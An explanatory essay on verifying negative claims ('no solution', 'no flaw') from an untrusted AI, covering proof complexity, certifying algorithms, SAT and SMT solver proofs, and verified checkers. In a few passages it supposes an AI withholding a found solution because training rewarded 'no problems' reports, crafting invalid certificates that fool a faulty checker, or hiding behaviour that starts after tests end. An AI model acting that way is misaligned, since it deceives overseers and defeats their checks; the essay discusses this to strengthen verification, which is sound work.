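# How to check an untrusted AI when it says that no solution or no flaw exists

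## Why "there is none" is harder to check than "here is one"

People now often ask AI systems whether a set of constraints has a solution, whether a change to a program has a bug, or whether another AI model behaves dangerously, and the correct answer may be no. Verifying negative answers means deciding when to accept them. Logicians and computer scientists worked on this problem for decades before language models existed, and much of what they found applies directly. The problem is most serious with an untrusted AI, whose answers nobody should accept without checking, because it may be wrong or its training may have rewarded it for convenient answers.

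A positive answer is a claim that something exists, such as a solution, a counterexample or a bug, and a negative answer is a claim that nothing of a stated kind exists. A puzzle with two unknowns shows how checking a negative answer differs from checking a positive one.

### Four clauses

Let x and y each be true or false, and consider three conditions:

(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y)

Each condition is a clause, a list of variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true. A formula is a collection of clauses that must all hold. Setting both x and y to true satisfies all three clauses, which is easy to check. That assignment is a witness, a concrete object that someone can test to confirm a positive answer.

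Now add a fourth clause, (not x or not y). No assignment works any more, and the formula is unsatisfiable. But there is no single assignment to point at that would show this. One has to go through the cases:

| x | y | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | (not x or not y) |
| true | false | (not x or y) |
| false | true | (x or not y) |
| false | false | (x or y) |

The table proves that the formula has no satisfying assignment, since it lists every assignment and each one breaks a clause, but it can be too long to check. With n variables it has 2^n rows, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) calls that number far beyond any computer. At a billion rows a second, the table would take about 40 trillion years. A satisfying assignment for a formula of the same size, if one exists, fits on a single line.

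Listing every case is not always necessary. A solver can derive a contradiction from the four clauses above in three logical steps, and on many large formulas a similar derivation is far shorter than the table. The theoretical limit is also lower than many researchers had assumed. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve formulas with three variables per clause must grow like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm handles formulas with any fixed number of variables per clause, and that its exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. But Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof and found that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the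 algorithm is guaranteed to beat trying every assignment only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the formula too large for anyone to write down.

### "I found none" and "none exists"

Suppose we ask an untrusted AI for an assignment that satisfies a formula with 100 variables. If it returns one, a few lines of code can test it and reject it if it breaks any clause. If it replies "none", the reply looks the same whether the AI has a proof, gave up after an hour, or has a bug that skipped the only branch containing a solution. It also looks the same if the AI found a solution and withheld it, perhaps because its training rewarded reports of no problems. Testing the assignments it returns therefore can't catch a wrong "none".

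The claim that no solution or flaw exists is about every possible case, including those the AI's search never reached. A search that finds none supports this claim only to the extent that it covered the possible cases, and the person receiving the answer usually cannot see how much it covered.

A certificate would close the gap. It is evidence, delivered with an answer, that a separate program called the checker can check without trusting whoever produced it. A satisfying assignment is a certificate for a positive answer, and the truth table above is a bulky one for a negative answer. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. It is complete if every true claim of its kind has some certificate that the checker accepts. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. With an untrusted AI, soundness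 comes first, because an unsound checker gives false assurance while an incomplete one leaves some questions unanswered.

Even with a sound checker, a user has to trust other things. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to prove the intended claim. It includes the checker, the compiler and hardware it runs on, and the specification, which is the precise statement of the claim. If someone checking whether a hospital rota is possible makes a mistake in turning it into clauses, a flawless certificate of unsatisfiability proves something about the wrong rota. Positive answers usually have a smaller trusted base. For questions about programs, Kirsch (2026) points out in *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* that a user can replay a found input in the original program and then has to trust only the interpreter that runs the replay.

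### How long a certificate has to be

A certificate is useful only if someone has time to read it. Complexity theory counts a certificate as short if its length is at most some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. For a question of length 100, the cube is a million, and a computer can read a certificate of that length in an instant, but one of length 2^100 would be far too long to read.

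NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For example, "Is this formula satisfiable?" is in NP because a satisfying assignment certifies a "yes". coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. If NP and coNP were the same class, every question with short certificates for "yes" would also have them for "no". The difference in the length of the evidence would then largely disappear, though finding a certificate could still be hard.

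Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, connected this abstract question to actual proofs. They defined a proof system as any fast procedure that turns strings of symbols into tautologies, which are formulas that are true under every assignment, and that produces every tautology from at least one string. That string is the tautology's proof. A formula F is a tautology exactly when "not F" is unsatisfiable, so, as *The Weak Rank Principle* (2026) puts it, a proof of the one is a refutation of the other. Stated for unsatisfiable formulas, their result is that a single proof system giving every such formula a short proof exists if and only if NP = coNP.

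If NP = coNP, then "is this formula unsatisfiable?" is an NP question, so every unsatisfiable formula has a short certificate that a computer can check. Conversely, suppose some proof system gives every unsatisfiable formula a short proof. Cook had shown that a fast program can rewrite any NP question as a question about whether some formula is satisfiable. If the answer to the original question is "no", that formula is unsatisfiable, and its short proof certifies the "no".

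Whether such a proof system exists was still unknown in December 2026, partly because the question is tied to the better-known problem of P versus NP. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. A fast method that answers correctly gives both the "yes" and the "no" answers, so if P equalled NP, NP would equal coNP. A proof that NP and coNP differ would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, as Cook and Reckhow noted. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), Fortnow described P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics and predicted no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He is pessimistic because a proof that P and NP differ would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, which is itself a negative claim about infinitely many candidates. Nobody has shown that NP and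 coNP differ, or that they are equal. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, November 2026) still treats their equality as an unresolved condition.

Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional proof system gives short proofs of everything. This has been proved for some systems, including resolution, which repeatedly combines two clauses into a new one until it reaches a contradiction. Czerner and colleagues recall that resolution refutations can be exponentially longer than the formula they refute. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) describes proving the same for stronger systems as the goal of the whole field of propositional proof complexity.

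An AI might therefore be right that no solution exists and still be unable to give a proof that anyone has time to check. This concerns the worst formulas, though, and Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity allows that P and NP could differ while solvers work fine on the problems people care about. Even so, a missing certificate is hard to interpret. The claim may be false, the shortest proof may be enormous, or the AI may not have produced a proof that exists.

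### Negative answers that fit on one line

For many questions a short certificate for "no" does exist, and a good algorithm can produce it with little extra computation. The standard example concerns colouring a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. The question is whether every vertex can be coloured red or green so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. A valid colouring proves "yes". Proving "no" by trying every colouring would again take 2^n cases, but a closed loop with an odd number of edges is a much shorter proof. Alternating colours around a loop of five vertices gives red, green, red, green, red, so the last vertex has the same colour as the first, which it is joined to, however the rest of the graph is coloured.

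*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses this example to introduce certifying algorithms, which deliver with each output a certificate that this particular output is correct. The paper's algorithm colours one vertex red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red and so on, and records which neighbour gave each vertex its colour. If every edge joins vertices of different colours, the colouring is the certificate. If some edge joins two vertices of the same colour, the algorithm follows the records back from both ends until the trails meet. Because the two ends have the same colour, the trails are either both even in length or both odd, so together they have an even number of edges. Adding the edge between the two ends closes a loop with an odd number of edges, which is the certificate that no two-colouring exists.

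The checker only has to confirm that the edges are in the graph, that they form a closed loop and that there is an odd number of them. The user must understand why an odd loop rules out a two-colouring, which takes a minute. The harder half of the theorem says that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd loop. This establishes completeness, meaning that the algorithm can always find a loop to show when no two-colouring exists, but a user who already has a valid loop doesn't need to know it.

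Systems of linear equations work the same way. The equations x + y = 1 and 2x + 2y = 3 have no solution, and the multipliers 2 and −1 prove it, because doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives 0 = −1. Mehlhorn explains in lecture slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, that a system Ax = b has no solution exactly when some list of multipliers c turns the left-hand side into zero and the right-hand side into a nonzero number. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving such systems, can compute either the solution or the multipliers.

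McConnell and colleagues count more than a hundred certifying algorithms. They contrast the approach with testing, which compares a program's output with known answers and, they write, "does not show the absence of bugs". A certificate works even when nobody knew the answer beforehand. Because it is evidence about the output rather than the program, it also lets people use a program too complicated for them to understand, which is roughly the position of someone using an AI.

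One argument for certifying algorithms applies less well to an untrusted AI. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) reports that the developers of LEDA, a software library, rebuilt its graph algorithms to be certifying from about 1995 and then found no errors in them for several years. An error could escape notice only if an algorithm produced a wrong output and the checker also accepted the invalid certificate, which is unlikely with ordinary bugs. But an AI under pressure to get its answers accepted may find exactly the invalid certificates that a faulty checker accepts. The checker then has to withstand something closer to an attack, which is a reason to keep it small and, where possible, to prove it correct.

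### Claims that a program never misbehaves

A formula has finitely many assignments, so if it is unsatisfiable, a table of every assignment can always serve as a certificate. A claim about a program may have no certificate at all. For example, "This program never performs a forbidden action" covers every moment of a run that may go on forever.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure that always finishes can decide such a property correctly for every program. Performing a forbidden action is one such property. To see why it can't be decided, suppose we take any program M and write a second program that simulates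 M internally and performs the forbidden action if and only if M stops. A procedure that could sort all programs into safe and unsafe would then also tell us which programs stop, which Turing proved impossible.

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that finds the verdict for every program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that any sound checker must also leave some safe programs without a certificate of any length, even one found by ingenuity or luck. Violations do have certificates. The number of the step at which the forbidden action happens is enough, because a checker can run the program that far and look. If every safe program had a certificate too, we could run M on one machine and try every possible certificate of safety for the wrapped program on another. One of the two would eventually succeed and tell us whether M stops, which no procedure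 can do for every M. The ingredients of this argument are classical, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges, and the paper extends it to other rules about visible behaviour. For each rule, the category that contains the program that never does anything visible has no complete system of certificates, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act later.

It is tempting to read something into a failed search for a certificate, and the same paper has a neat construction that shows why one should not. Fix a sound checker. Write a program that goes through all possible certificates, looking for one that this checker would accept as proof of the program's own safety, and that performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The checker cannot accept any such certificate, because accepting it would make the program unsafe and the checker unsound. The search therefore never succeeds, the program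 never acts, and it is safe without having any certificate that says so. Someone who tried a trillion certificates, found none and concluded that the program was dangerous would be wrong. (A stronger checker could certify this program, but would then miss another one built in the same way.)

Finding no violation does not show that none is possible. Pérez-Acle imagines a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and misbehaves if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any test of feasible length. Yet a certificate of its safety would prove the conjecture, which was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026.

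Time limits only partly remove this difficulty. If a program may run for only T steps, a checker can find out what it does by running it for T steps in a sandbox. But a checker that reads the code and finishes well before the limit must sometimes err or decline to answer, because some program can run that checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

The theorems are about all programs at once, and they don't prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe, which people do regularly. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical" and that short tests were usually right. This result is less reassuring for code from an untrusted AI than for code that came about by accident, because the AI's code is hardly a random sample and might contain behaviour that starts only after the test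 ends.

Someone who has to act on a negative answer can still ask for three main kinds of evidence. The best is a proof that a checker accepts, because it covers every case in the specification. If nobody can supply a proof, a measured search may have to do. Such a search comes with an account of what it covered and a test of how often it finds a flaw that is known to be there. The third option is to have a capable opponent try to refute the claim, either by finding a counterexample or by questioning the AI that made it. The opponent's failure is stronger evidence the better equipped and more motivated the opponent was.

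## SAT solvers: from wrong answers to compulsory proofs of unsatisfiability

Checked proofs of negative answers are most routine in SAT solving. SAT solvers are programs that decide whether a collection of clauses is satisfiable. Engineers use them to verify hardware and software, usually hoping for the answer "unsatisfiable". To check a circuit, they write a formula whose satisfying assignments are the ways the circuit could misbehave, so if the formula has none, the circuit is correct. If a solver wrongly answers "unsatisfiable", a faulty circuit passes verification, and for years users had little evidence for the answer beyond the solver's output.

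### How clause learning works

Most solvers build an assignment step by step. The solver guesses a value for one variable and then looks for clauses in which every literal (a variable or its negation) is false except one that has no value yet. Such a clause forces the remaining literal to be true, which may force others in turn. This process is called unit propagation. If every variable gets a value and no clause fails, the formula is satisfiable. If propagation makes every literal of some clause false, the solver has reached a conflict. It works out which earlier assignments caused the conflict, adds a clause that forbids that combination, undoes some guesses and continues. *25 years of SAT* (Biere, 2022) gives the whole loop in about a dozen lines of pseudocode.

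Take again the four clauses that no assignment satisfies:

1. (x or y)
2. (x or not y)
3. (not x or y)
4. (not x or not y)

Suppose the solver guesses that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, and clause 2 fails. This was the only guess, so the solver learns that x must be true, records this as clause 5, which contains just the literal x, and takes back the guess. Now clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails. There is no guess left to take back, so the solver learns the empty clause, which has no literals and cannot be satisfied, and answers "unsatisfiable".

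Competitive solvers are much more complicated than this loop. They learn thousands of clauses per second and discard most of them, as Fleury (2024) explains in *SAT solvers*. Nearly all of these solvers now also interrupt the search to simplify the formula, using many techniques. A mistake in any of these can remove the only solution.

### Wrong answers from leading solvers

Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere (2010), in *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers*, knew of no earlier rigorous publication on automated testing of such solvers. They wrote three generators of random formulas, produced 10,000 formulas with each, and gave every solver thirty seconds per formula. In about five hours, this testing found defects in six of 13 solver binaries from the 2007 SAT Competition, where research groups compare their solvers. Five of the 13 answered "unsatisfiable" for formulas that provably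 had a solution. One of the five was PicoSAT, which had come second in the competition's industrial category. Another, MiraXTv3, ran several threads and could answer either way on the same formula, depending on how the computer scheduled them.

The solvers from the 2009 competition did better. Among 16 binaries, two crashed on some formulas and one sometimes printed assignments that did not satisfy the formula, but none gave a wrong verdict. Later accounts have overstated the study's findings. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Parallel SAT Solver Portfolios with Clause Sharing and Inprocessing* (Philipp, 2016) counts these three solvers among those that "returned incorrect results", and Fleury writes that the study found nearly all SAT solvers to be buggy. Still, five wrong out of 13 is a serious problem for programs that people use to approve circuits.

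When all the solvers in these tests agreed that a formula was unsatisfiable, Brummayer and colleagues did not check further, because they thought it highly unlikely that all were wrong. That is reasonable for small random formulas, but it doesn't help someone whose formula took one solver a month and could not be solved by the others. Heule (2016), in *Proofs of Unsatisfiability*, argued for proofs on the grounds that a mathematical result needs a stronger justification than a yes or no from a program known to have errors.

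Hardware model checkers, which decide whether a circuit can ever reach a bad state, had similar trouble. After a glitch in one track of their 2011 competition, Biere (2011) proposed in *enforcing witnesses* that a model checker should have to supply a witness for each violation it reported, and should lose its place in the ranking if a witness was wrong. Jason Baumgartner replied that this would help, but that incorrect "unsatisfiable" answers might be very hard to rule out. In the thread *HWMCC'12 results announced* (2012), a participant pointed out that the model checker suprove11 had reported a violation where several others, working on a different version of the same problem, had found none. Replaying a witness exposes a false alarm like that one, but does not detect a wrong answer of "safe".

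### A log that works as a proof

In the example above, the solver learned two clauses, x and the empty clause. Those two clauses, written in order, are a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, and a much simpler program can check the proof.

The check for each clause is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP. To check the clause x, the checker assumes x is false and runs unit propagation. Clause 1 then makes y true, which violates clause 2, so x cannot be false, and the checker adds x to the formula as clause 5. The empty clause has nothing to negate, so the checker runs unit propagation without assuming anything. Clause 5 makes x true and clause 3 makes y true, which violates clause 4 and completes the proof. If clause 4 had been missing from the formula, propagation would have stopped with x and y both true and no conflict, and the checker would have rejected the log. This would have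 been correct, because that assignment satisfies the other three original clauses.

Learned clauses pass this test because each one forbids a combination of assignments that led the solver to a conflict by propagation. When the checker negates the clause, it restores that combination and can reach a conflict in the same way. The solver therefore only has to log each clause as it learns it, without recording its guesses or the reasons for them.

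In the files that solvers write, x is 1, y is 2, a minus sign means "not", and 0 ends a list. This is the complete proof in RUP and in LRAT, a later format:

| Clause | RUP | LRAT |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 0 | 5 1 0 1 2 0 |
| empty | 0 | 6 0 5 3 4 0 |

The first LRAT line gives the new clause the number 5, states it, and then lists clauses 1 and 2 as hints, meaning the clauses to use in checking it. The second line gives the empty clause the number 6 and lists clauses 5, 3 and 4 as hints. A RUP checker has to search for the clauses that propagate, possibly among millions, whereas an LRAT checker goes through the hinted clauses in order and confirms that each one before the last forces a literal and that all the literals in the last one are false. If a hint is wrong, the checker rejects the step, so hints can save time without anyone having to trust them.

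An older alternative was to record every resolution step. The four clauses take three steps: clauses 1 and 2 give x, clauses 3 and 4 give "not x", and these two results give the empty clause. For real solvers, Heule reports that a learned clause typically depends on about 400 others and that recording all these links can multiply memory use by 100. A list of clauses is far smaller, but the checker has to reconstruct the links.

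Two changes made this reconstruction fast enough to be practical. Solvers began to log the clauses they deleted as well as those they learned. This can double the size of the proof, but the checker no longer has to propagate through deleted clauses. Checkers also began to work backwards from the empty clause, marking the clauses that each step used and skipping the rest, because many learned clauses are not needed to derive the final contradiction.

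### Steps that do not follow from the formula

RUP can only add clauses that follow from the existing ones, but solvers also add clauses that don't. They may introduce a new variable as an abbreviation or, when solutions come in symmetrical pairs, exclude one of each pair. Such clauses rule out some satisfying assignments, which is harmless as long as at least one remains whenever the formula had any.

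DRAT (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology), the format that became standard, allows such clauses under a condition that a program can test. Let C be the new clause and l one of its literals. For every clause that contains "not l", the checker joins C with the rest of that clause and tests by RUP whether the result follows from the formula. It accepts C if every test succeeds.

This is safe because any assignment that satisfies the formula but not C can be changed to satisfy both. Under such an assignment, every literal of C is false, including l. Flipping l to true satisfies C and can break only clauses containing "not l". For each such clause D, the checker has established that either C or the rest of D is true. C was false before the flip, so the rest of D must contain a true literal, which the flip doesn't change, and D stays satisfied.

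For example, a solver can introduce w as an abbreviation for "x and y" by adding (w or not x or not y), (not w or x) and (not w or y). The first clause passes on the literal w because no clause contains "not w" yet. The second passes because joining it with the rest of the first, (not x or not y), gives a clause that contains both x and "not x", which is always true. The third passes in the same way.

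Unlike RUP, this condition depends on which clauses are absent, so deleting a clause can make a previously invalid addition valid. If a formula has no clauses at all, a solver may add x or "not x", but once it has added one, the other fails the test. *Two Flavors of DRAT* (Rebola-Pardo and Biere, 2019) showed that the fastest checkers ignore certain deletion instructions, because carrying them out would disrupt the data structures that make propagation fast. These checkers therefore accept some proofs that are incorrect by the format's own definition and reject some that are correct. They are still sound, because ignoring a deletion amounts to editing the proof before checking it, and if the edited proof is a correct refutation, the formula is unsatisfiable even if the original proof was flawed. *Complete and Efficient DRAT Proof Checking* (Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe) later presented a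 checker that follows the definition with negligible overhead, and reported that the two versions of DRAT give different verdicts relatively often on proofs from real solvers.

### Pigeons and holes

Whether a short proof exists can depend on which proof steps are permitted. Pigeonhole formulas encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. This is obviously impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of every resolution refutation of these formulas grows exponentially with n.

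RUP proofs for pigeonhole formulas also grow exponentially. Each RUP step expands into a chain of resolution steps, with at most about one step per variable, so a short RUP proof would yield a short resolution proof, and Haken showed that none exists. A solver that only propagates and learns clauses from conflicts produces a RUP proof as it runs, so it also needs exponential time on these formulas, however well it chooses which assignments to try.

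Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that new variables get round the problem. If n + 1 pigeons fitted into n holes, we could remove the last pigeon and the last hole, and move any other pigeon in that hole to the place the last pigeon had left. Then n pigeons would fit into n − 1 holes. For each remaining pigeon i and hole j, a new variable stands for "pigeon i is in hole j after the move", which means that i was already in j, or i was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in j. Repeating this step eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole, which contradicts the clauses directly. DRAT permits these new variables, and the length of the whole proof grows only as a fixed power of n.

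Even stronger proof steps can avoid the new variables. Biere describes propagation redundancy (PR), in which the solver justifies a new clause with an assignment that satisfies it. The checker uses this assignment to confirm that any solution violating the clause could be turned into one that satisfies it. Mathematicians do something similar when they write "without loss of generality". PR gives short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas, and a translation into DRAT needs only one additional variable.

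A missing certificate may therefore mean only that the checker's rules are too weak. Extending the rules helps but makes the checker more complicated.

### When proofs became compulsory

Proposals for checking both resolution proofs and lists of learned clauses date from 2003. According to Biere, the SAT Competition had separate tracks for solvers with proofs in 2007, 2009 and 2011. It first made proofs a condition of entry in 2013, in the sequential tracks for unsatisfiable formulas (SAT Competition, 2013). Solvers could use resolution or RUP, and every participant chose a format based on RUP, according to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014). In 2014 the competition accepted only DRAT. Heule's *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (2016) lists ease of output as the format's first design goal, so that many solvers would support it.

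The requirement reached the main track, in which solvers face satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas together, in 2016, although sources disagree about the date. Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo (2017), who organised the 2016 event, state in *SAT Competition 2016* that in the main track they counted an unsatisfiable formula as solved only if the solver produced a valid DRAT proof. In most other tracks a bare claim was enough. *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving* (Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues, 2024) also gives 2016, but Biere's slides give 2013. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) says that "this year" the organisers would require certificates from all main-track participants, as if the rule were new. However, the same sentence appears on another edition's *Certified UNSAT* page, and SAT Race's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* (2019) already included proofs.

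The penalties became stricter too. Under the rules of SAT Competition (2014), a wrong answer disqualified a solver, but a rejected proof of unsatisfiability did not. By 2026, a rejected proof also led to disqualification, according to SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*. A solver that gives a probably correct answer with a doubtful proof now risks disqualification.

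Since 2023, participants have been able to choose between several checkers. In 2025, the organisers gave each solver 5,000 seconds per formula and the checking tools another 45,000 seconds. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a formula counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. In 2026, the solving limit was again 5,000 seconds, with 32 GB of memory, and every main-track solver had to produce certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*).

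Hardware model checkers followed in 2024, when their competition began to require certificates in its bit-level safety track, as Biere (2025) reports in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*. Such a certificate is a circuit that simulates the original and has an inductive property, which holds at the start and is preserved by every step. If the property also excludes the bad states, the circuit can never reach one. A tool called Certifaiger checks these conditions with SAT solvers.

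### What the proofs cost

During the 2014 competition a few solvers produced proofs of more than 100 GB, which was the storage limit, and the organisers responded with a binary version of DRAT that takes about a third of the space. Proofs in mathematics have grown far larger:

| Negative claim | Size of the proof |
|---|---|
| No sequence of 1,161 terms, each +1 or −1, keeps all sums over terms d, 2d, 3d, ... between −2 and 2 (Erdős discrepancy) | 13 GB |
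| No colouring of 1 to 7,825 in two colours avoids a Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) in one colour | 200 TB |
| No colouring of 1 to 161 in five colours avoids a + b = c in one colour (Schur number five) | 2 to 4 PB |

The first size is from Heule and the second from Biere. For Schur number five, Biere lists 4 petabytes, while Heule's original 2018 paper gives 2. In the Pythagorean problem, the numbers up to 7,824 have a suitable colouring, which takes less than a kilobyte to record at one bit per number. With 7,825 included, no suitable colouring exists, and the proof of this is 200 billion times as large.

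Checking takes time as well as space. Heule wrote in 2016 that his checker, DRAT-trim, needed about as long as the solver had. On the Erdős problem, working backwards let it skip only about a million of the 6.8 million learned clauses. In 2025, Codel and colleagues gave the same rough estimate for checking in general, but noted that LRAT checking is much faster. Individual proofs can take longer to check than to find. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports no incorrect certificates that year, but 44 cases in which a checker ran out of time. Each counted as unsolved, even if the solver was right.

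At first, a separate tool worked out the hints that make LRAT fast after the solver had finished, which meant redoing the search for the right clauses. Fleury and colleagues then extended the solver CaDiCaL to write the hints itself, which Fleury says did not slow it down. A solver already knows which clauses it used, so writing the hints takes it little extra work and saves the checker a great deal. The choice of solver can then depend on whether checking time counts. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) report that CaDiCaL is slower than their other solver, Kissat, at solving alone, but that producing and checking a proof takes much less time in total with CaDiCaL. The competition ranks solvers by solving time, and in 2025 the organisers asked whether to add a track that counts both solving and checking time.

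### Why checkers needed proofs of their own

If a checker has a bug, it may accept a false proof. According to Rebola-Pardo and Biere, DRAT-trim had 1,600 lines of C code in 2019. That is far fewer than a solver has, but enough to contain an unnoticed error. DRAT-trim also needs the same intricate data structures as a solver to propagate quickly. Fleury mentions that people found some bugs in an unverified checker.

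Researchers responded by proving checkers correct with proof assistants, programs that accept a theorem only if a small kernel verifies every step. Biere lists verified checkers from 2017 in three proof assistants, Coq, ACL2 and Isabelle. The hints made this practical. A DRAT checker has to search, and fast search code is hard to verify, but an LRAT checker only follows the hints. A fast, unverified program can therefore read the solver's proof and add the hints, and a verified program then checks the result against the original formula. A bug in the first program may cause the second to reject a good proof, but cannot make it accept a bad one.

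Two of the tool chains in SAT Competition's *Output Format* for 2026 work this way. In GRAT, by Peter Lammich, an unverified generator called gratgen prepares the proof for a checker verified in Isabelle. In the other, dpr-trim prepares proofs for cake_lpr, a checker by Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen that also accepts PR steps. The correctness proof of cake_lpr extends to the machine code that the processor runs, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. The trusted base then consists mainly of the hardware, the proof assistant, and the translation of the user's question into clauses, which no proof checker verifies.

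One could instead verify the solver itself, as Fleury did with IsaSAT. Its correctness theorem covers every possible formula, so users don't need to store or check a proof for each answer. But Fleury reports that full verification takes a great deal of time and produces a solver that is slower than the best ones and supports fewer techniques. By Fleury's account, IsaSAT lacked variable elimination, the most important simplification in use, which nearly every other solver had. Biere adds that verification usually means writing a solver from scratch.

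Checking each answer suits the field better than verifying the solver. Researchers change their solvers every year, often in ways they can justify only by experiment, and each change to a verified solver might need a new proof of correctness. If the solver instead outputs a proof with each answer, they can change anything as long as the proofs pass the checker. A small checker, verified once, can then check the answers of dozens of solvers, including those that nobody has time to verify or that no human wrote. However, the guarantee covers only answers that come with a proof. A solver that produces proofs may still crash, run forever or make a mistake that the checker catches only after a week of computation.

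### What the requirement excludes

Compulsory proofs can keep good techniques out of a competition. In 2016 the solver BreakIDCOMiniSatPS exploited symmetries in formulas but could not log what it did, so it entered only the No-Limits track, which did not require proofs. It won "very decisively", in the words of Balyo and colleagues, with 178 formulas solved against 162 for the runner-up. Heule describes a problem about graphs with 18 vertices that takes a solver one second with symmetry breaking and weeks without it.

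Proofs of symmetry breaking were already possible then, since researchers had shown in 2015 how to express it in DRAT, but they were hard to produce. Rebola-Pardo and Biere name symmetry breaking and parity reasoning (working with equations about whether sums are odd or even) as techniques for which solvers need special procedures that generate whole fragments of proof. Researchers have responded by extending the proof formats. VeriPB, one of the checkers that participants can choose, accepts reasoning about linear inequalities as well as clauses. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that a solver combining Kissat with the symmetry-breaking tool Satsuma won the 2026 main track, where certificates are compulsory. This came ten years after the requirement had shut out a symmetry-breaking solver. For techniques that still have no proofs, the organisers opened an Experimental Track in 2026,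 in which an entry wins an award only if it outperforms one of the top three solvers of the main track.

Proofs are harder to produce for parallel solvers, which run many solvers on the same formula and let them exchange learned clauses. Philipp explains that the separate logs cannot simply be merged into one DRAT proof. For example, if the formula is empty, one solver may add x and another may add "not x". Either addition alone leaves the formula satisfiable, but together they contradict each other. Solvers avoid the contradiction by restricting which clauses they share, and a proof format has to reflect those restrictions. Philipp designed one such format, and in 2026 Götz, Dörr and Schreiber presented another, PalRUP, which lets many processors write and check a proof at the same time.

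A checker can also verify each clause as a parallel solver learns it, so that nobody has to store the proof. Evidence on how much this affects performance is mixed. In 2024 a version of the parallel solver Mallob with such live checking came third in the parallel track, solving 345 formulas against the winner's 353, according to results from Heule and colleagues. In 2026 SAtRes, the group that develops Mallob, found that its live-checked version did significantly worse than the unchecked one. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because the checked version also used CaDiCaL in place of the faster Kissat. The same group announced the first formally verified program for this kind of live checking in *FMCAD'26* (2026).

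For now, solvers in the parallel track must provide a satisfying assignment when they answer "satisfiable" but need no proof when they answer "unsatisfiable". Mallob won the track in 2026 by solving 300 formulas in at most 1,000 seconds each, more than the main-track winner solved with five times the time limit, so some of the most powerful solving still produces "unsatisfiable" answers without proof. This matters more now that AI systems such as SATLUTION write solvers. The 2026 rules created sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers and applied each track's existing requirements to them, so an AI-written solver had to prove every "unsatisfiable" answer in the main track but not in the parallel track.

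## SMT solvers: proofs that must also cover arithmetic, data types and rewriting

SAT solvers work only with variables that are true or false, but most programs compute with numbers, strings and arrays. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers accept formulas about such data. A theory is a set of rules for one kind of data, such as integers, real numbers, strings or bit-vectors (the fixed-length binary numbers that processors use). The solver decides whether any values make the whole formula true. The best-known SMT solvers include z3 and CVC4, whose successor is cvc5.

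Program verifiers use these solvers to show that code is correct. Suppose a program takes a number x that is at least 0 and computes y = x + 1, and y should always be positive. The verifier uses the solver to search for a counterexample, which would be values satisfying x ≥ 0, y = x + 1 and y ≤ 0. As with circuits, "unsatisfiable" means that no input breaks the property, so if the solver gives that answer wrongly, the verifier will report that the property holds when it doesn't.

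Whether the formula has a solution also depends on the theory. It has none over the mathematical integers, but x = 2,147,483,647 is a solution over signed 32-bit numbers, because adding 1 wraps round to −2,147,483,648. A proof from the solver cannot show that the verifier picked the wrong theory.

### Wrong answers from z3 and CVC4

In 2009, Brummayer and Biere presented the results of testing SMT solvers with generated formulas. Barrett (2009), in *New SMT debugging tools available*, told the field's mailing list that they had found "an impressive number of bugs", and that many developers had vowed never to release a new version without running their tools. Yet for the next ten years, nearly all the known soundness bugs were found through applications that used the solvers, according to Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing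 SMT Solvers*.

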